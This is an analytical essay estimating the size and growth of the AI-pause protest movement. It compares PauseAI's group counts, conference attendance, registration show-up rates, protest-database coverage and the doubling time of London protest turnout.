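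*Local Group Leader*, a recruitment notice on a volunteer-listings website, gives the lowest figure, describing PauseAI US as active in 20 cities. The notice is undated but was online by March 2026, and its text is a machine-written summary of something older. The role requires five to 15 hours a week, so the notice probably doesn't summarise De Simone's call of the previous spring. Twenty may be the closest available figure for 2025, but it could also be from early 2026.

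The other three figures are easier to date:

- An online comment of March 2026 gave the number of groups as 35.
- An attendee at the Washington conference in April wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that the organisation had about 30 and was aiming for about 75 that year.
- By May, PauseAI US was telling donors that it had "founded over 50 local groups across 25 states".

One explanation is that "founded" includes groups that have since stopped meeting. If PauseAI US had founded 50 groups and only 30 to 35 were active, 15 to 20 (30 to 40%) had lapsed.

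The other explanation is rapid growth. The attendee mentioned the figure of 30 along with a goal for the year, so it may date from January rather than April. In that case, PauseAI US could have had 30 groups in January, 35 in March and just over 50 in May, and would have been well on its way to 75. Both explanations fit the numbers. A list of groups with the date of each one's last meeting would show which is right, but PauseAI US doesn't seem to have published one.

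PauseAI US doesn't tell donors what it takes to found a group. PauseAI, the worldwide organisation, keeps its own list of groups and requires very little to start one. Its guide tells local organisers to set up a group chat and post the invitation link on Discord, after which moderators add the group to the website. The guide advises organisers to find a partner, but one person could complete these steps in an evening.

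In a section on groups that "fizzle out" as their volunteers lose interest, the same guide recommends social events, enjoyable tasks and continuous recruitment. It has no instruction to report groups that have stopped meeting, so dormant groups could easily stay on the list. PauseAI US may well be stricter, since it recruits and trains its local leaders and expects regular hours from them.

The number of groups is also weak evidence of the number of people. One of the guide's example goals is to build a team of ten volunteers. Fifty American groups would have 500 volunteers if each had ten, but only 100 if each consisted of a leader and a partner. The crowd that PauseAI US gathered at the Capitol in April 2026 was closer to 100, but many volunteers would have been unable to travel to Washington on a Monday.

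In Europe, national groups manage and coach their own local groups, and some have begun to track them. PauseAI Germany records its groups' performance against a set of indicators, so it should know which ones are still active. PauseAI France launched ten local groups between December 2025 and about June 2026. Like the American figure, this counts all groups launched, including any that have since closed, although fewer of the French groups will have had time to close.

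### From no staff to a small team

PauseAI had no full-time staff for at least its first nine months. It registered as a foundation in February 2024, and for some time afterwards it told donors that it still couldn't afford to employ anyone full-time. Its first full-time employee was Ella Hughes, the organising director, who started around the end of 2024 and was due to leave a year later. PauseAI's leaders recall that two contractors helped run the London conference of June 2025, and Hughes may have been one of them.

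In September 2025, after a grant from the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI advertised four paid positions: a policy director, a community manager and leaders for the British and French chapters. These can't simply be counted as four additional people. Miller was already leading the British chapter, and Fournes had worked full-time without pay for two years, mostly on building the French one, so paying chapter leaders may not have brought in anyone new. The policy director's post seems to have been vacant nine months later, when PauseAI's leaders listed it among the positions they would fill if they raised more money.

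Before its leadership changed in December 2025, PauseAI had a leadership team of around 20 people, with a different subset at each meeting. It then hired an executive team and several country organisers. This replaced a large group of part-time decision-makers with a few paid ones, so the smaller team does not mean that PauseAI shrank. PauseAI France also had employees by mid-2026. Neither the federation nor PauseAI US seems to have published a staff total, and PauseAI US describes its staff only as small.

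### Who travels to a conference

Attendance at PauseCons gives a better idea of the size of PauseAI's committed core than any membership total, because attending takes at least a weekend and usually requires travel. The organisers also know roughly how many people they fed and housed.

The newsletter reports "over 50" people at the first, in London in June 2025. Miller's figure is about 60, so the true number was probably between 50 and 60.

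PauseAI had planned the second for Brussels in December 2025, but moved it to 21 to 23 February 2026 because several attendees and speakers couldn't come so close to Christmas. Around 80 people from 15 countries took part, according to PauseAI's leaders. The programme ended with a public conference in the European Parliament, attended by eight of its members as well as aides and journalists. The 80 appear to be the people who came for the training, since the leaders say they went home with stronger organising skills.

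*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account, gives the best figure for attendance at the Washington conference in April 2026. De Simone had arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people, not counting cancellations. This is a minimum for attendance, since some participants may have had no meeting. PauseAI US organised this conference itself and had never held a national one before, so it doesn't continue the series from London and Brussels.

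The two conferences of 2026 brought together about 140 volunteers within two months, if few people went to both. The movement's committed core must be larger than that, because many people can't take the time off or afford the journey. The conferences also attracted some less committed people, since PauseAI offered free accommodation in London and Brussels. It isn't clear whether the totals include speakers and staff.

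The London and Brussels conferences are the fairest to compare because PauseAI UK ran both for the global organisation and offered similar training at each. Attendance rose by a third or somewhat more in the eight months between them. In the same period, the crowd at PauseAI UK's largest protest at least doubled, even counting only PauseAI's share of the February march. The number of people willing to march for an afternoon therefore seems to have grown faster than the number willing to spend a weekend learning to organise, although British volunteers, who hold the largest protests, had to travel further to Brussels than to London.

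## Sign-ups, event databases and the reliability of self-reported figures

PauseAI's London conference has both a sign-up total and an attendance figure, which is rare. PauseAI UK lists 96 registrants as "Went" on the event page, while Miller says about 60 volunteers came. Such pairs of figures show roughly how many people to expect from a given number of registrations. They are also one of the few checks on the groups' own headcounts, because outsiders have rarely counted attendance.

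### From registrations to people

PauseAI (2025) lists 129 people as "Went" for the Google DeepMind protest, held the day after the conference. With 60 to 75 people present, the show-up rate was 47% to 58%.

| Event | Registrations | Attendance | Show-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopAI at OpenAI, 22 February 2025 | 75 | 24 to 35 | 32% to 47% |
| PauseCon London, 28 to 29 June 2025 | 96 | 50 to 60 | 52% to 63% |
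| Google DeepMind, 30 June 2025 | 129 | 60 to 75 | 47% to 58% |
| King's Cross march, 28 February 2026, PauseAI only | 227 | Perhaps 150 | 66% |

The DeepMind protest's turnout rate is probably higher than an ordinary London protest would achieve. If 30 of the protesters came from the conference and had all registered, that leaves 99 other registrants and 30 to 45 other protesters, a rate of 30% to 45%, almost the same as StopAI's in San Francisco. People who have already flown in for the weekend can easily join a protest on the Monday, whereas someone who signed up at home a fortnight earlier may have forgotten about it.

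The 227 registrations for the February 2026 march are less certain. The total comes from the commenter on PauseAI UK's chart, though Miller didn't dispute it in his reply. One copy of PauseAI UK's sign-up page from before the march shows 24 people "Going", and another, with a different title, shows 92. If the final total was 227, more than half of the registrants signed up after the second copy was saved. An early count can therefore be far too low, and the seven people "Going" to London's February 2025 protest may have been only the first to register.

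Dividing the 300 marchers by the 227 registrations gives 132%, which is not a true show-up rate because the registrations cover only PauseAI's sign-ups, and some marchers came through Pull the Plug and the smaller partners. Pull the Plug had its own sign-up page, and a separate form for the march, *March Against The Machines*, invited people to bring a friend, so some marchers were presumably not on any sign-up list.

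There are two ways to avoid the mistake of dividing all the marchers by PauseAI's sign-ups alone. One is to count only the marchers who came for PauseAI, which gives a turnout rate of 66% if there were 150 of them. The other is to include both groups' sign-ups. Miller says Pull the Plug had fewer than PauseAI's 227, so the two groups together had fewer than 454, and 300 marchers would mean a rate above 66%.

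Either way, the rate is higher than for the DeepMind protest. The march may have attracted more people who hadn't registered, or the figure of 300 may be too high. At the DeepMind rate, 227 registrations would have meant 106 to 132 PauseAI supporters at the march, somewhat fewer than the 150 or more that Miller's account implies.

Two marchers had different impressions of PauseAI's share of the march. One thought that about half of the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's, which is consistent with 150 PauseAI marchers. But organisers were handing out placards, so the split partly reflects how many each group had brought. The other guessed from sign-ups that Pull the Plug's people outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one, which would mean 75 PauseAI marchers and a show-up rate of 33%. Miller was better placed to know the sign-up totals, so his account of them deserves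 more weight.

He also points out that PauseAI's sign-ups grew, as its headcounts did, but more slowly. Registrations rose by 76% between the DeepMind protest and the march, from 129 to 227, while the headcount rose four- or fivefold and PauseAI's estimated share of it at least doubled. Comparing registrations has the advantage that both totals come from PauseAI's own pages and exclude Pull the Plug's sign-ups. The comparison is still imperfect, because the conference probably added to the sign-ups in June.

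Across the four events, between about 32% and 66% of registrants showed up, so turnout could double between two protests without any change in registrations. Registration totals are useful for comparing events by the same organiser, but they give only a rough idea of how many people came.

### What the Crowd Counting Consortium would record

A protest database could provide figures that depend less on the organisers, and the obvious one for the United States is the Crowd Counting Consortium's. According to the consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, its staff run a program that searches online newspapers and broadcasters every day. They add protests they find through news searches and activists' social media accounts, and some that members of the public submit.

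An event qualifies if it makes a political demand, is free and open to the public, and doesn't mainly aim to harm people. There is no minimum size, so one person with a sign counts. Training sessions and panel discussions don't qualify, which rules out the PauseCons but not the protests held alongside them.

Each protest gets a row with columns for the organisations involved, their demands, any arrests, and the lowest and highest estimates of the crowd. Coders never enter expected turnout. If nobody has described the crowd, they try to count it in photographs or videos. If that fails, they look for a Facebook event page and use the number of people who "went". If none of these methods works, they leave the size blank.

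The Facebook rule would work poorly for pause protests if coders extended it to Luma. They would record a crowd of 40 for the StopAI protest whose page marked 40 people as "Went", but the show-up rate from StopAI's February protest suggests a crowd of 13 to 19. For the DeepMind protest, they would record 129, about twice the real crowd.

The following entries apply the guidelines to some of the known American protests. The guidelines cover the years up to 2024, so the 2025 entries are based on the assumption that the Consortium kept the same rules.

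| Protest | Evidence of size | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023, San Francisco | Participant's estimate | 30 | 40 |
| 21 October 2023, Boston | None | Blank | Blank |
| 13 May 2024, San Francisco | Reporter's "about a dozen" | 12 | 12 |
| 9 to 11 February 2025, New York | None; three rows, one for each day | Blank | Blank |
| 22 February 2025, StopAI at OpenAI | Two press figures | 24 | 35 |
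| September 2025, StopAI hunger strike | One named man; a row for each day | 1 | 1 |

The figure for May 2024 comes from KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*, which reports about a dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on a Monday morning, ahead of the Seoul meeting. The day and occasion match the international protest of 13 May 2024. KQED's count is one of two for PauseAI protests in the United States before 2026. The article is also independent evidence that people gathered at a second site that day, besides London.

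The dozen people at the later protest were 60% to 70% fewer than the 30 to 40 who came to the San Francisco protest of October 2023. The earlier protest was on a Saturday, which probably explains some of the difference. But these are the only two headcounts from the same American city for PauseAI protests before 2026.

The hunger strike shows how counting rows can mislead. Coders make a new row for each day of a continuing protest, so Reichstadter's 30 days outside Anthropic would become 30 events with one participant each. StopAI would seem to have had its busiest month by far because of one man's protest.

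The Consortium's arrest column counts people whom police arrested or detained, but not those who only received a citation, so the figure can depend on the coder's source. For StopAI's February 2025 blockade, a coder who relied on the student newspaper would enter three arrests, while one who had only the District Attorney's statement that police "cited" the protesters might enter none.

Crowd sizes are often missing even for ordinary protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium had no crowd size for about half of the 980 events it recorded in February 2021 (*Monthly Review*, 2021). The other half had 29,000 to 35,000 participants in total, an average of about 60 to 70 per event. At least one crowd exceeded 1,000, which pulls the average above the size of a typical protest. The month also fell during the pandemic. Even so, a protest of 30 or 40 people isn't unusually small by American standards.

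PauseAI supporters held or planned at least eleven American protests between May 2023 and February 2025, counting each day in New York separately, but only two of them (18%) have a headcount. The Crowd Counting Consortium treats missing sizes as zeros when it adds up participants, so a total for these protests would be far too low. Large events get much better coverage. For the nationwide No Kings protests of June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *New data shows No Kings was one of the largest days* (2025) reports that the Consortium had sizes for 82% of the events, though its estimate of total attendance ranged from 2 to 4.8 million.

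The Crowd Counting Consortium is also more likely to find some protests than others. In a separate post, *Dude, Where's My Protest?*, it explained that reporters prefer confrontation to polite marches with signs, and that they lose interest in a cause as its protests become routine. StopAI's blockades are therefore more likely to get into the data than PauseAI's lawful protests. A fall in the number of recorded PauseAI protests after 2023 could just mean that local newsrooms had lost interest.

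Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the Crowd Counting Consortium's data and the groups' own lists of protests, so it isn't clear how many pause protests the Consortium recorded. Anyone could make the comparison, since the Consortium's *View / Download the Data* links to event sheets up to 2024, and *Crowd Counting Consortium*, from Harvard's Ash Center, provides a download that continues from 2025.

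Someone looking for these protests could search the organisations column for "PauseAI" and "StopAI", with and without a space. They would also have to search the demands, because coders leave the organisations column blank if their sources name no group. A match doesn't always prove that a protest took place, because coders can enter an announced protest in advance and delete it only if they learn that the organisers cancelled it.

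### Records that reach beyond the United States

The Consortium's compiled data leaves out other countries, so researchers can't use it to check the London series. ACLED, which collects data on protests and political violence internationally, is better suited to that. However, ACLED doesn't seem to have published a count of pause protests, and readers could easily misinterpret its broader findings on AI. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) reports that demonstrations against data centres are increasing. Many people who oppose a data centre near their town have no view on a pause, so this increase shouldn't be counted as growth in the pause movement.

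The other international record, *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, is a log of AI protests that began on an online forum in July 2025. Its author planned monthly updates on demonstrations, strikes, petitions and phone campaigns. The first instalment goes back only to late May 2025, so it cannot be used to check the first two years of protests.

The first instalment has nine entries for recent protests and campaigns. Most concern Palantir, the war in Gaza, data centres or the work of animators and voice actors. The only pause protest among them, at Google DeepMind, is also the only entry with a crowd size. The log lists StopAI's protest of 25 July as a forthcoming event.

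The log seems to have missed no pause protests in those weeks, but there was only one to record, so this is a very small test. There is also some reason to doubt how well the log's author knew PauseAI. The author described the group as not specifically in favour of a moratorium, but on the sign-up page for that protest, PauseAI called a moratorium on frontier AI development its "ultimate goal". The figure of 60 could still be right, but this suggests that the author may have got it from someone else.

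### Organisers, police and small crowds

People usually assume that organisers exaggerate and suspect the police of undercounting. Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?* gives examples from London. Organisers of a pro-Palestine march in November 2023 claimed 800,000 people attended, while the police said 300,000. Tommy Robinson, who organised the "Unite the Kingdom" march of September 2025, claimed three million, while the police estimated at most 150,000.

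Police estimates aren't always the lowest. Milad Haghani, a specialist in crowd dynamics, estimated from footage that 60,000 to 90,000 people attended the September march, and thought even 150,000 was far too high. Full Fact reported that when Robinson's supporters marched again in May 2026, claims on social media reached two million, while police estimated about 60,000.

These gaps come from crowds that nobody can count directly. Estimators have to multiply the area of the crowd by an estimate of how tightly people are standing. Full Fact's experts could dismiss the claim of three million because that many people wouldn't fit into the streets. That argument doesn't work for a pause protest, because a crowd of 300 or 500 would fit easily in King's Cross. At one person per square metre, 300 people would fill 30 metres of a road ten metres wide, and 500 would fill 50 metres.

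Organisers' figures for pause protests have been much closer to other people's, at least for standing crowds.

| Protest | Organisers | Someone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, May 2024 | About 20 | "20 or so", reporters | 1 |
| London, June 2025 | 75, as a commenter read the chart | About 60, protest log | 1.25 |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200 | About 150, a speaker | 1.3 |
| London, February 2026 | 300 | 300, a marcher; 100 at the start, Evans | 1 to 3 |
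| Pro-Palestine march, November 2023 | 800,000 | 300,000, police | 2.7 |
| Unite the Kingdom, September 2025 | 3 million | At most 150,000, police | At least 20 |

Four pause protests are too few to establish a rule, and some of the outside figures may have come from organisers. But for the two crowds of under 100, the organisers' and outside figures differed by at most 15 people. A false figure for a crowd that size is easy to disprove by counting heads in a good photograph. It would be a mistake to divide PauseAI's figures by 2.7 just because organisers of huge marches have exaggerated by that much.

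The marcher who put the February 2026 crowd at about 300 gave an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. That range includes Pull the Plug's figure, but also a much smaller crowd than PauseAI claimed. He disliked most of the speeches and had no obvious wish to flatter the organisers, although he is a friend of PauseAI UK's deputy director and showed her his account before publishing it. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, another attendee, sayyesdono, wrote of "a few hundred people", which the Consortium would also record as 300. The two accounts therefore give the organisers' figure more support than their press release alone does.

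There doesn't seem to be a published police estimate of turnout for any pause protest, so the usual comparison between police and organisers' estimates isn't possible. The Metropolitan Police may have an unpublished one for the February march, because PauseAI UK told marchers that it had liaised with the force.

"News and Geolocated Social Media Accurately Measure Protest Size Variation" (Sobolev et al., 2020), which is on the Crowd Counting Consortium's list of academic work, is more encouraging about the press. If reporters can tell larger protests from smaller ones, their vague descriptions are useful for ranking crowds by size. But a protest of 20 people may have no reporter and only a couple of public posts, which isn't enough for either method.

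For small protests, the larger bias may come from organisers publishing headcounts only when they are good. PauseAI announced "more than 300" on the day of the 2026 march, but gave no headcount for its coordinated protests of May 2024 or February 2025. London's low turnout in February 2025 became public mainly through a chart a year later. If organisers tend not to report low turnouts, the missing figures will on average be lower than the published ones. However, PauseAI did report the 25 people in Amsterdam, and PauseAI UK chose to include its worst protest in the chart.

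### Testing the organisers' claims

Miller's claim in the February 2026 press release that every protest "we hold" was bigger than the last doesn't match PauseAI UK's own chart. As the commenter read it, turnout rose from one protest to the next only two times out of four between November 2023 and February 2026. If "we" meant PauseAI as a whole, the Amsterdam protest is another exception, because it drew 25 people after a much larger crowd had protested at Google DeepMind.

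Miller was more exact when a reader went through the chart with him, and he acknowledged that the February 2025 dip was an anomaly. An organiser's answer to a specific question therefore seems to be better evidence than a statement in a press release, even when both come from the same person.

He publicly admitted how uncertain his figure for the 2026 march was while he was asking for money, which is evidence of his candour. His figure was also lower than Pull the Plug's 500, but this is weak evidence of caution because the 500 covered the whole day. He also softened his wording slightly, from "more than 300" on the day to "around 300" in his later appeal.

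PauseAI tends to claim record protests before anyone has counted the crowd. On the sign-up page for the 2026 march, PauseAI UK said it expected "the largest ever protest focused exclusively on the risks of AI". On the day, PauseAI announced that it had been the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. PauseAI UK had also promised that the DeepMind protest would be its biggest ever. Both predictions seem to have come true. But an organiser who chooses the headline in advance only needs to be confident that the crowd is bigger than last time, so the headline shows at most which of two crowds was larger.

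In his funding appeal, Miller called the February 2026 march "the largest AI protest in the world", a broader claim that doesn't account for the Hollywood strikes.

Forecasts of actual numbers have been less accurate. PauseAI expected more than 100 people at Google DeepMind, and 60 to 75 came. StopAI said that at least six people would risk arrest in February 2025, and a reporter found five at the door. These two cases support the Consortium's rule of ignoring expected turnout, though they don't prove that the groups always overestimate.

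Some of PauseAI's figures agree with one another. In the press release about the march, PauseAI described itself as "active in more than 14 countries", which fits the 15 national groups it had reported three months earlier. Both numbers come from PauseAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm that either is accurate.

### How far to trust each kind of figure

The grades below are judgements based on these comparisons. A figure graded "high" is good enough to compare two protests of similar size. A "fair" figure can show a doubling but not a smaller change, and a "low" figure can't reliably show even a doubling.

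| Kind of figure | Trust as evidence of turnout | Likely error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named people, such as the two at DeepMind in 2023 | High | None or one or two people | Exact minimum |
| Arrests | High for the arrests, low for support | One or two people, depending on whether citations count | Willingness to risk arrest |
| Reporter's count of a standing crowd under 50 | High | A few people either way | Baseline for later protests |
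| Organiser's or participant's peak for a standing crowd under 100 | Fair to high | Perhaps a quarter too high | Comparison with the same organiser's other protests |
| Anyone's estimate of a march of several hundred | Fair | A third too high to 40% too low | A range, with the partners named |
| Registrations after the event | Fair | Turnout is a third to two thirds of the total | Growth in one organiser's sign-ups |
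| Registrations before the event | Low | Final total may be more than double | Early minimum for sign-ups |
| "Dozens" or "hundreds" in the press | Low | Several times too low | Minimum |
| Organiser's total for a whole day | Low | Unknown; includes people who came and went | Upper limit |
| Planned sites | Low | Unknown; some protests fall through | Geographic ambition |
| Undefined membership totals | Low | Severalfold, depending on the definition | None until the group defines them |
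| "Biggest ever" | Low | Gives no size | Ranking, if other evidence agrees |
| Forecasts and targets | None | Too high in both known cases | The organisers' plans |
| "Thousands", from a volunteer in an allied group | None | At least sixfold | None |

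## Whether turnout was flat, slow or accelerating

In 2026 Joseph Miller and Michaël Trazzi, who organised pause marches in London and San Francisco respectively, disagreed publicly about how fast London's protests had grown. Both were looking at PauseAI UK's chart, but they disagreed partly about the arithmetic and partly about what "accelerating" means.

### Three answers that can be tested

Turnout was flat if counting error could explain any recorded rise. An organiser's count of a small crowd can be off by a quarter, so two protests of 40 people could be recorded as 30 and 50. A later count is therefore good evidence of growth only if it is more than two thirds higher than an earlier one.

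Turnout counts as slow if it grew at a steady or falling monthly percentage rate. The name is a little misleading because a steady rate can be high. For example, a crowd that doubles every seven months more than triples in a year.

Turnout was accelerating if its percentage growth rate rose, so that each doubling took less time than the one before. Showing this requires at least three turnout counts, since two give only one growth rate.

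Turnout that grows at a constant rate can look as if it is accelerating. Suppose a protest draws 20 people and turnout then doubles every seven months, to 40, 80, 160 and 320. The growth rate stays at about 10% a month, but the first doubling adds 20 people and the fourth adds 160. On a chart with a linear scale the line bends upwards, and someone who attended all five protests would probably feel that growth was speeding up.

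Miller has used "accelerate" in both senses. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, he reported "(very) roughly exponential growth", with attendance doubling about every seven months, which is a constant growth rate. When Trazzi questioned this, Miller replied that the chart's main point was that the protests were growing and that the growth was accelerating. That fits a constant rate only if "accelerating" means that attendance rose by a larger number each time. Elsewhere in the article, he hoped to "continue and accelerate this trend", which must mean raising the rate.

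### The seven-month claim

Miller had a theory of why protests should grow exponentially. He assumed that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry. If AI capabilities grow exponentially, he expected the number of worried people to do the same.

A bell curve alone doesn't produce steady doubling. If the threshold starts four standard deviations below the average and moves towards it in steps of one standard deviation, the first step multiplies the number of worried people by about 43, the second by 17 and the third by 7. The number keeps rising, but its growth rate falls. A steady growth rate would require the evidence to arrive in ever larger steps, which is possible if AI progress is speeding up. Miller also says that concern doesn't automatically turn into organised action, so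 the theory is better at predicting worry than turnout.

Trazzi was the commenter who went through PauseAI UK's chart. He made three objections to the claim:

- The protests of November 2023 and May 2024 had the same turnout.
- The protest of February 2025 was surprisingly small.
- The last figure, 300 marchers in February 2026, included people who had come with Pull the Plug.

He put the number of people who had come specifically for a pause at 20, 20, 40 and 150, and didn't think these figures clearly showed a doubling every seven months.

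Trazzi organises protests as the leader of Stop the AI Race, so he knows how hard crowds are to count. He may also compete with PauseAI UK for donors and for the title of largest march, but his comments show little sign of rivalry. He called Miller one of the most competent people in the field and wanted PauseAI UK to get its funding, and the group had shown his documentary in Parliament. He also warned that he had written quickly and might have made errors.

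Miller accepted most of this. He said he hadn't meant seven months as a precise figure and that all the numbers were rough. In his view, the February 2025 protest was small because he had put far less work into it, and turnout always follows organising effort. He agreed that 300 might overstate the trend, but pointed out that sign-ups, which covered only PauseAI, had also risen.

The exact number matters for projections. Trazzi calculated that 300 marchers, doubling every seven months, would become about 10,000 by February 2029, and gave the trend a very rough 50% chance of holding. A march of 150 that doubled every ten months would instead reach about 1,800 by then.

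### Reworking the sum

The doubling time between two counts is the number of months between them times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the later count over the earlier one. Turnout rose from 20 on 1 November 2023 to 300 on 28 February 2026, a fifteenfold increase in 27.9 months. The natural logarithm of 15 is 2.71 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is 7.1 months, and Miller's figure is correct for the first and last points on the chart. The doubling time is about ten months if the later count includes only the 150 people who may have marched for PauseAI.

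The problem is in the period between the first and last protests. The table compares the actual counts with the turnout that each rate predicts, starting from 20 people at Bletchley Park.

| Protest | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 10 months | Actual turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 20 | 20 | About 20 |
| 13 May 2024 | 38 | 31 | "20 or so" |
| February 2025 | About 90 | About 58 | Probably under 20 |
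| 30 June 2025 | 144 | 80 | 60 to 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | 317 | 139 | 300, of whom perhaps 150 for PauseAI |

If turnout had doubled every seven months, the crowd outside the science ministry in May 2024 would have been nearly twice the size reporters saw, and the crowd at Google DeepMind in June 2025 about twice the size. A ten-month doubling time fits better, particularly for DeepMind, but is still far off for February 2025.

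Splitting the period shows whether the rate changed. The last column gives the range if each count could be a quarter too high or too low.

| Period | Counts | Doubling time, months | With errors of a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to June 2025 | 20 to 60–75 | 10 to 13 | 8 to 24 |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | 20 to 60–75 | 7 to 9 | 5 to 16 |
| November 2023 to February 2026, PauseAI's share | 20 to 150 | 10 | 8 to 13 |
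| November 2023 to February 2026, everyone | 20 to 300 | 7 | 6 to 9 |
| June 2025 to February 2026, PauseAI's share | 60–75 to 150 | 6 to 8 | 4 to 30 |
| June 2025 to February 2026, everyone | 60–75 to 300 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 6 |

Counting errors matter far more over short periods. If one count is a quarter too high and the other a quarter too low, the result is off by about three quarters of a doubling. That makes little difference to the four doublings between 20 and 300, but it can wipe out most of the single doubling between 75 and 150. (If the same organiser always overestimates by a quarter, the errors cancel and the doubling time is right.)

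The doubling time also depends on the starting date. Turnout was the same in November 2023 and May 2024. Either start is defensible, but starting in May leaves out six months without growth and shortens the doubling time to June 2025 by about a third. Starting even earlier makes a bigger difference. If 35 people came to Parliament Square on 21 October 2023, which is consistent with PauseAI UK's figure of "fewer than 50", the doubling time to June 2025 was 18 to 26 months. Starting with the two men outside DeepMind in May 2023 gives a doubling time of under five months to the march of 300, but almost any group that survives will grow quickly from two people.

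London's turnout accelerated if everyone in the February 2026 march counts, but much of that acceleration came from adding a partner. Steady growth to the size of the whole march would have put 138 people at DeepMind in June 2025 if measured from November 2023, or 110 if measured from May 2024. Both figures are well above what anyone reported. PauseAI's own turnout is consistent with a steady rate over the period as a whole. Steady growth to its share of the march would have put 84 people at DeepMind if measured from November 2023, or 71 if measured from May 2024, and the estimates of 60 to 75 are close enough to both that counting error could explain the difference.

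Trazzi's own numbers support acceleration better than Miller's do. If 40 people came to DeepMind to call for a pause and 150 came to the march, turnout took 20 months to double the first time and about four months each time after that. His figures are good evidence against a constant seven-month doubling, but they don't show that growth was slow.

Leaving out the volunteers who had come to London for PauseCon has a similar effect. Suppose 30 of them joined the DeepMind protest, leaving 30 to 45 other people. Turnout would then have taken 17 to 34 months to double before June 2025, and only three to five months afterwards. But nobody counted the visitors, and this acceleration would disappear if most of them had gone home before the protest.

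The sign-ups are less affected by these problems. PauseAI's registrations rose from 129 for the DeepMind protest to 227 for the February march, a doubling time of just under ten months. Excluding 30 conference visitors from the first total shortens the doubling time to about seven months. The increase supports Miller's point that PauseAI's own following was growing, but two totals give only one growth rate, so they can't show whether growth was accelerating.

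### Steady doubling or one step up

Miller began to spend most of his time on PauseAI UK in about spring 2025. Every available count from before then is around 20 or lower, and both later counts are at least three times as high. That looks more like a sudden jump than gradual growth. On this reading, London always had perhaps a hundred people who would come to a pause protest if somebody worked to get them there, but nobody had the time until 2025.

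A step up in turnout in spring 2025 fits the five counts from November 2023 to February 2026 better than steady doubling does. The step typically misses the counts by a factor of 1.3, and steady doubling by a factor of 1.7. Fitting the step requires a typical turnout before and after it, about 18 and 100, while fitting steady doubling requires a starting size and a rate. The counts used include 67 people for DeepMind, 150 for the February 2026 march and a guess of 15 for February 2025. The step still fits better with any guess below 20 for February 2025.

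Without the February 2025 protest, steady doubling fits better instead, missing by a factor of 1.2 while the step still misses by 1.3. The choice between them therefore depends on one small protest for which no exact turnout figure is available.

Miller said he had put less work into that protest, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with an exponential curve. Anyone who adjusts the low turnout figure for effort should also adjust the high ones, and there is no record of the hours spent on any of the protests.

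He seems to believe that staff matter a great deal. He put the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20% with PauseAI UK's current funding and staff, and at around 50% with ten staff. He also cites London's larger protests, compared with those in other countries, as some evidence that PauseAI UK's work makes a difference, though he concedes that there are "a million confounders". People in London and elsewhere saw much the same AI progress, so if that alone drove turnout, Amsterdam's protests should have grown like London's. PauseAI drew only about 25 people in Amsterdam in December 2025, but there is no earlier Dutch headcount, so this is only weak evidence that something besides AI progress affected turnout.

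A single step up in 2025 doesn't fully explain the turnout either. If turnout had moved to a new level that year and stayed there, the February 2026 march should have drawn about as many PauseAI supporters as the DeepMind protest. It seems to have drawn two to two and a half times as many, which is more than counting error should produce. A single step could still fit if the march was smaller than its organisers thought. If it peaked at 200 people and half were there for PauseAI, those 100 supporters would be at most two thirds more than the DeepMind crowd.

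Organising work could also produce compound growth, rather than a single jump. Miller has said that for larger events such as protests, PauseAI UK invites everyone who has ever been to one of its events. Each talk, social evening or protest therefore lengthens the invitation list for the next protest. If a fixed share of the list always comes and each person brings a fixed number of newcomers, turnout will grow exponentially even if the public becomes no more worried about AI. That growth would be real, but it would depend on the group continuing to hold events.

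### The same test outside London

The growth rate of PauseAI's American protests depends heavily on which protest is counted first. Turnout was 30 to 40 people in San Francisco in October 2023 and close to 100 in Washington in April 2026, which gives a doubling time of 17 to 22 months. Starting instead from the dozen people in San Francisco in May 2024 gives seven and a half months. American growth can therefore be described as slow or as fast as London's, depending on the starting point. Neither rate is a reliable measure of growth, because the Washington rally was in another city and followed a national conference.

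The planned site counts are easier to classify. They show growth at a falling rate, though only in plans. PauseAI planned protests in seven cities in October 2023, 14 or 15 in May 2024 and 18 in February 2025. The first increase doubled the count in six to seven months. At the pace of the second, doubling would have taken about two to three years. The number of cities added also fell, from seven or eight to three or four, so growth in sites wasn't accelerating even in the loose sense. The November 2024 protests don't fit into this series because their count of three sites is a minimum.

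The number of national groups also grew slowly. PauseAI counted 13 countries in September 2025 and 15 in November. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that PauseAI doesn't run, lists 16 chapters on a page that mentions events of March 2026. One is PauseAI US, which isn't part of the federation, and excluding it leaves 15, the same as in November. The list has no Indian chapter, so it can't exactly match the set PauseAI counted, but it shows no sign of acceleration.

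No useful growth rate can be calculated for American local groups. Longterm Wiki says PauseAI US has six, while other figures from the spring of 2026 range from about 30 to over 50. The same Longterm Wiki page separately mentions local groups in more than 30 cities worldwide, and it may define a local group more strictly than PauseAI US does. Treating the six as an old count and the 50 as a current one would give a more than eightfold increase, but this would reflect the difference between the sources rather than any growth.

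Conference attendance is a little more informative. It rose from 50 or 60 people in London to about 80 in Brussels eight months later. At that rate, attendance would double in 12 to 19 months, compared with six to eight months for PauseAI's share of protest turnout over the same period.

### What the protests of late 2026 change

In February 2026 Miller told Transformer that the London march would be "tiny compared to what comes next". PauseAI UK's next march, on 21 November, is the best test of that prediction because it had no partner to complicate the comparison. But estimates of its turnout range from "hundreds" in A News to about 1,000, a TASS figure published in Подмосковье сегодня.

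Even 200 people would be ten times the turnout of November 2023, so turnout at London's protests was not flat over the three years. It would also be twice the roughly 100 people implied by a single step up in turnout, so that explanation would need a second step.

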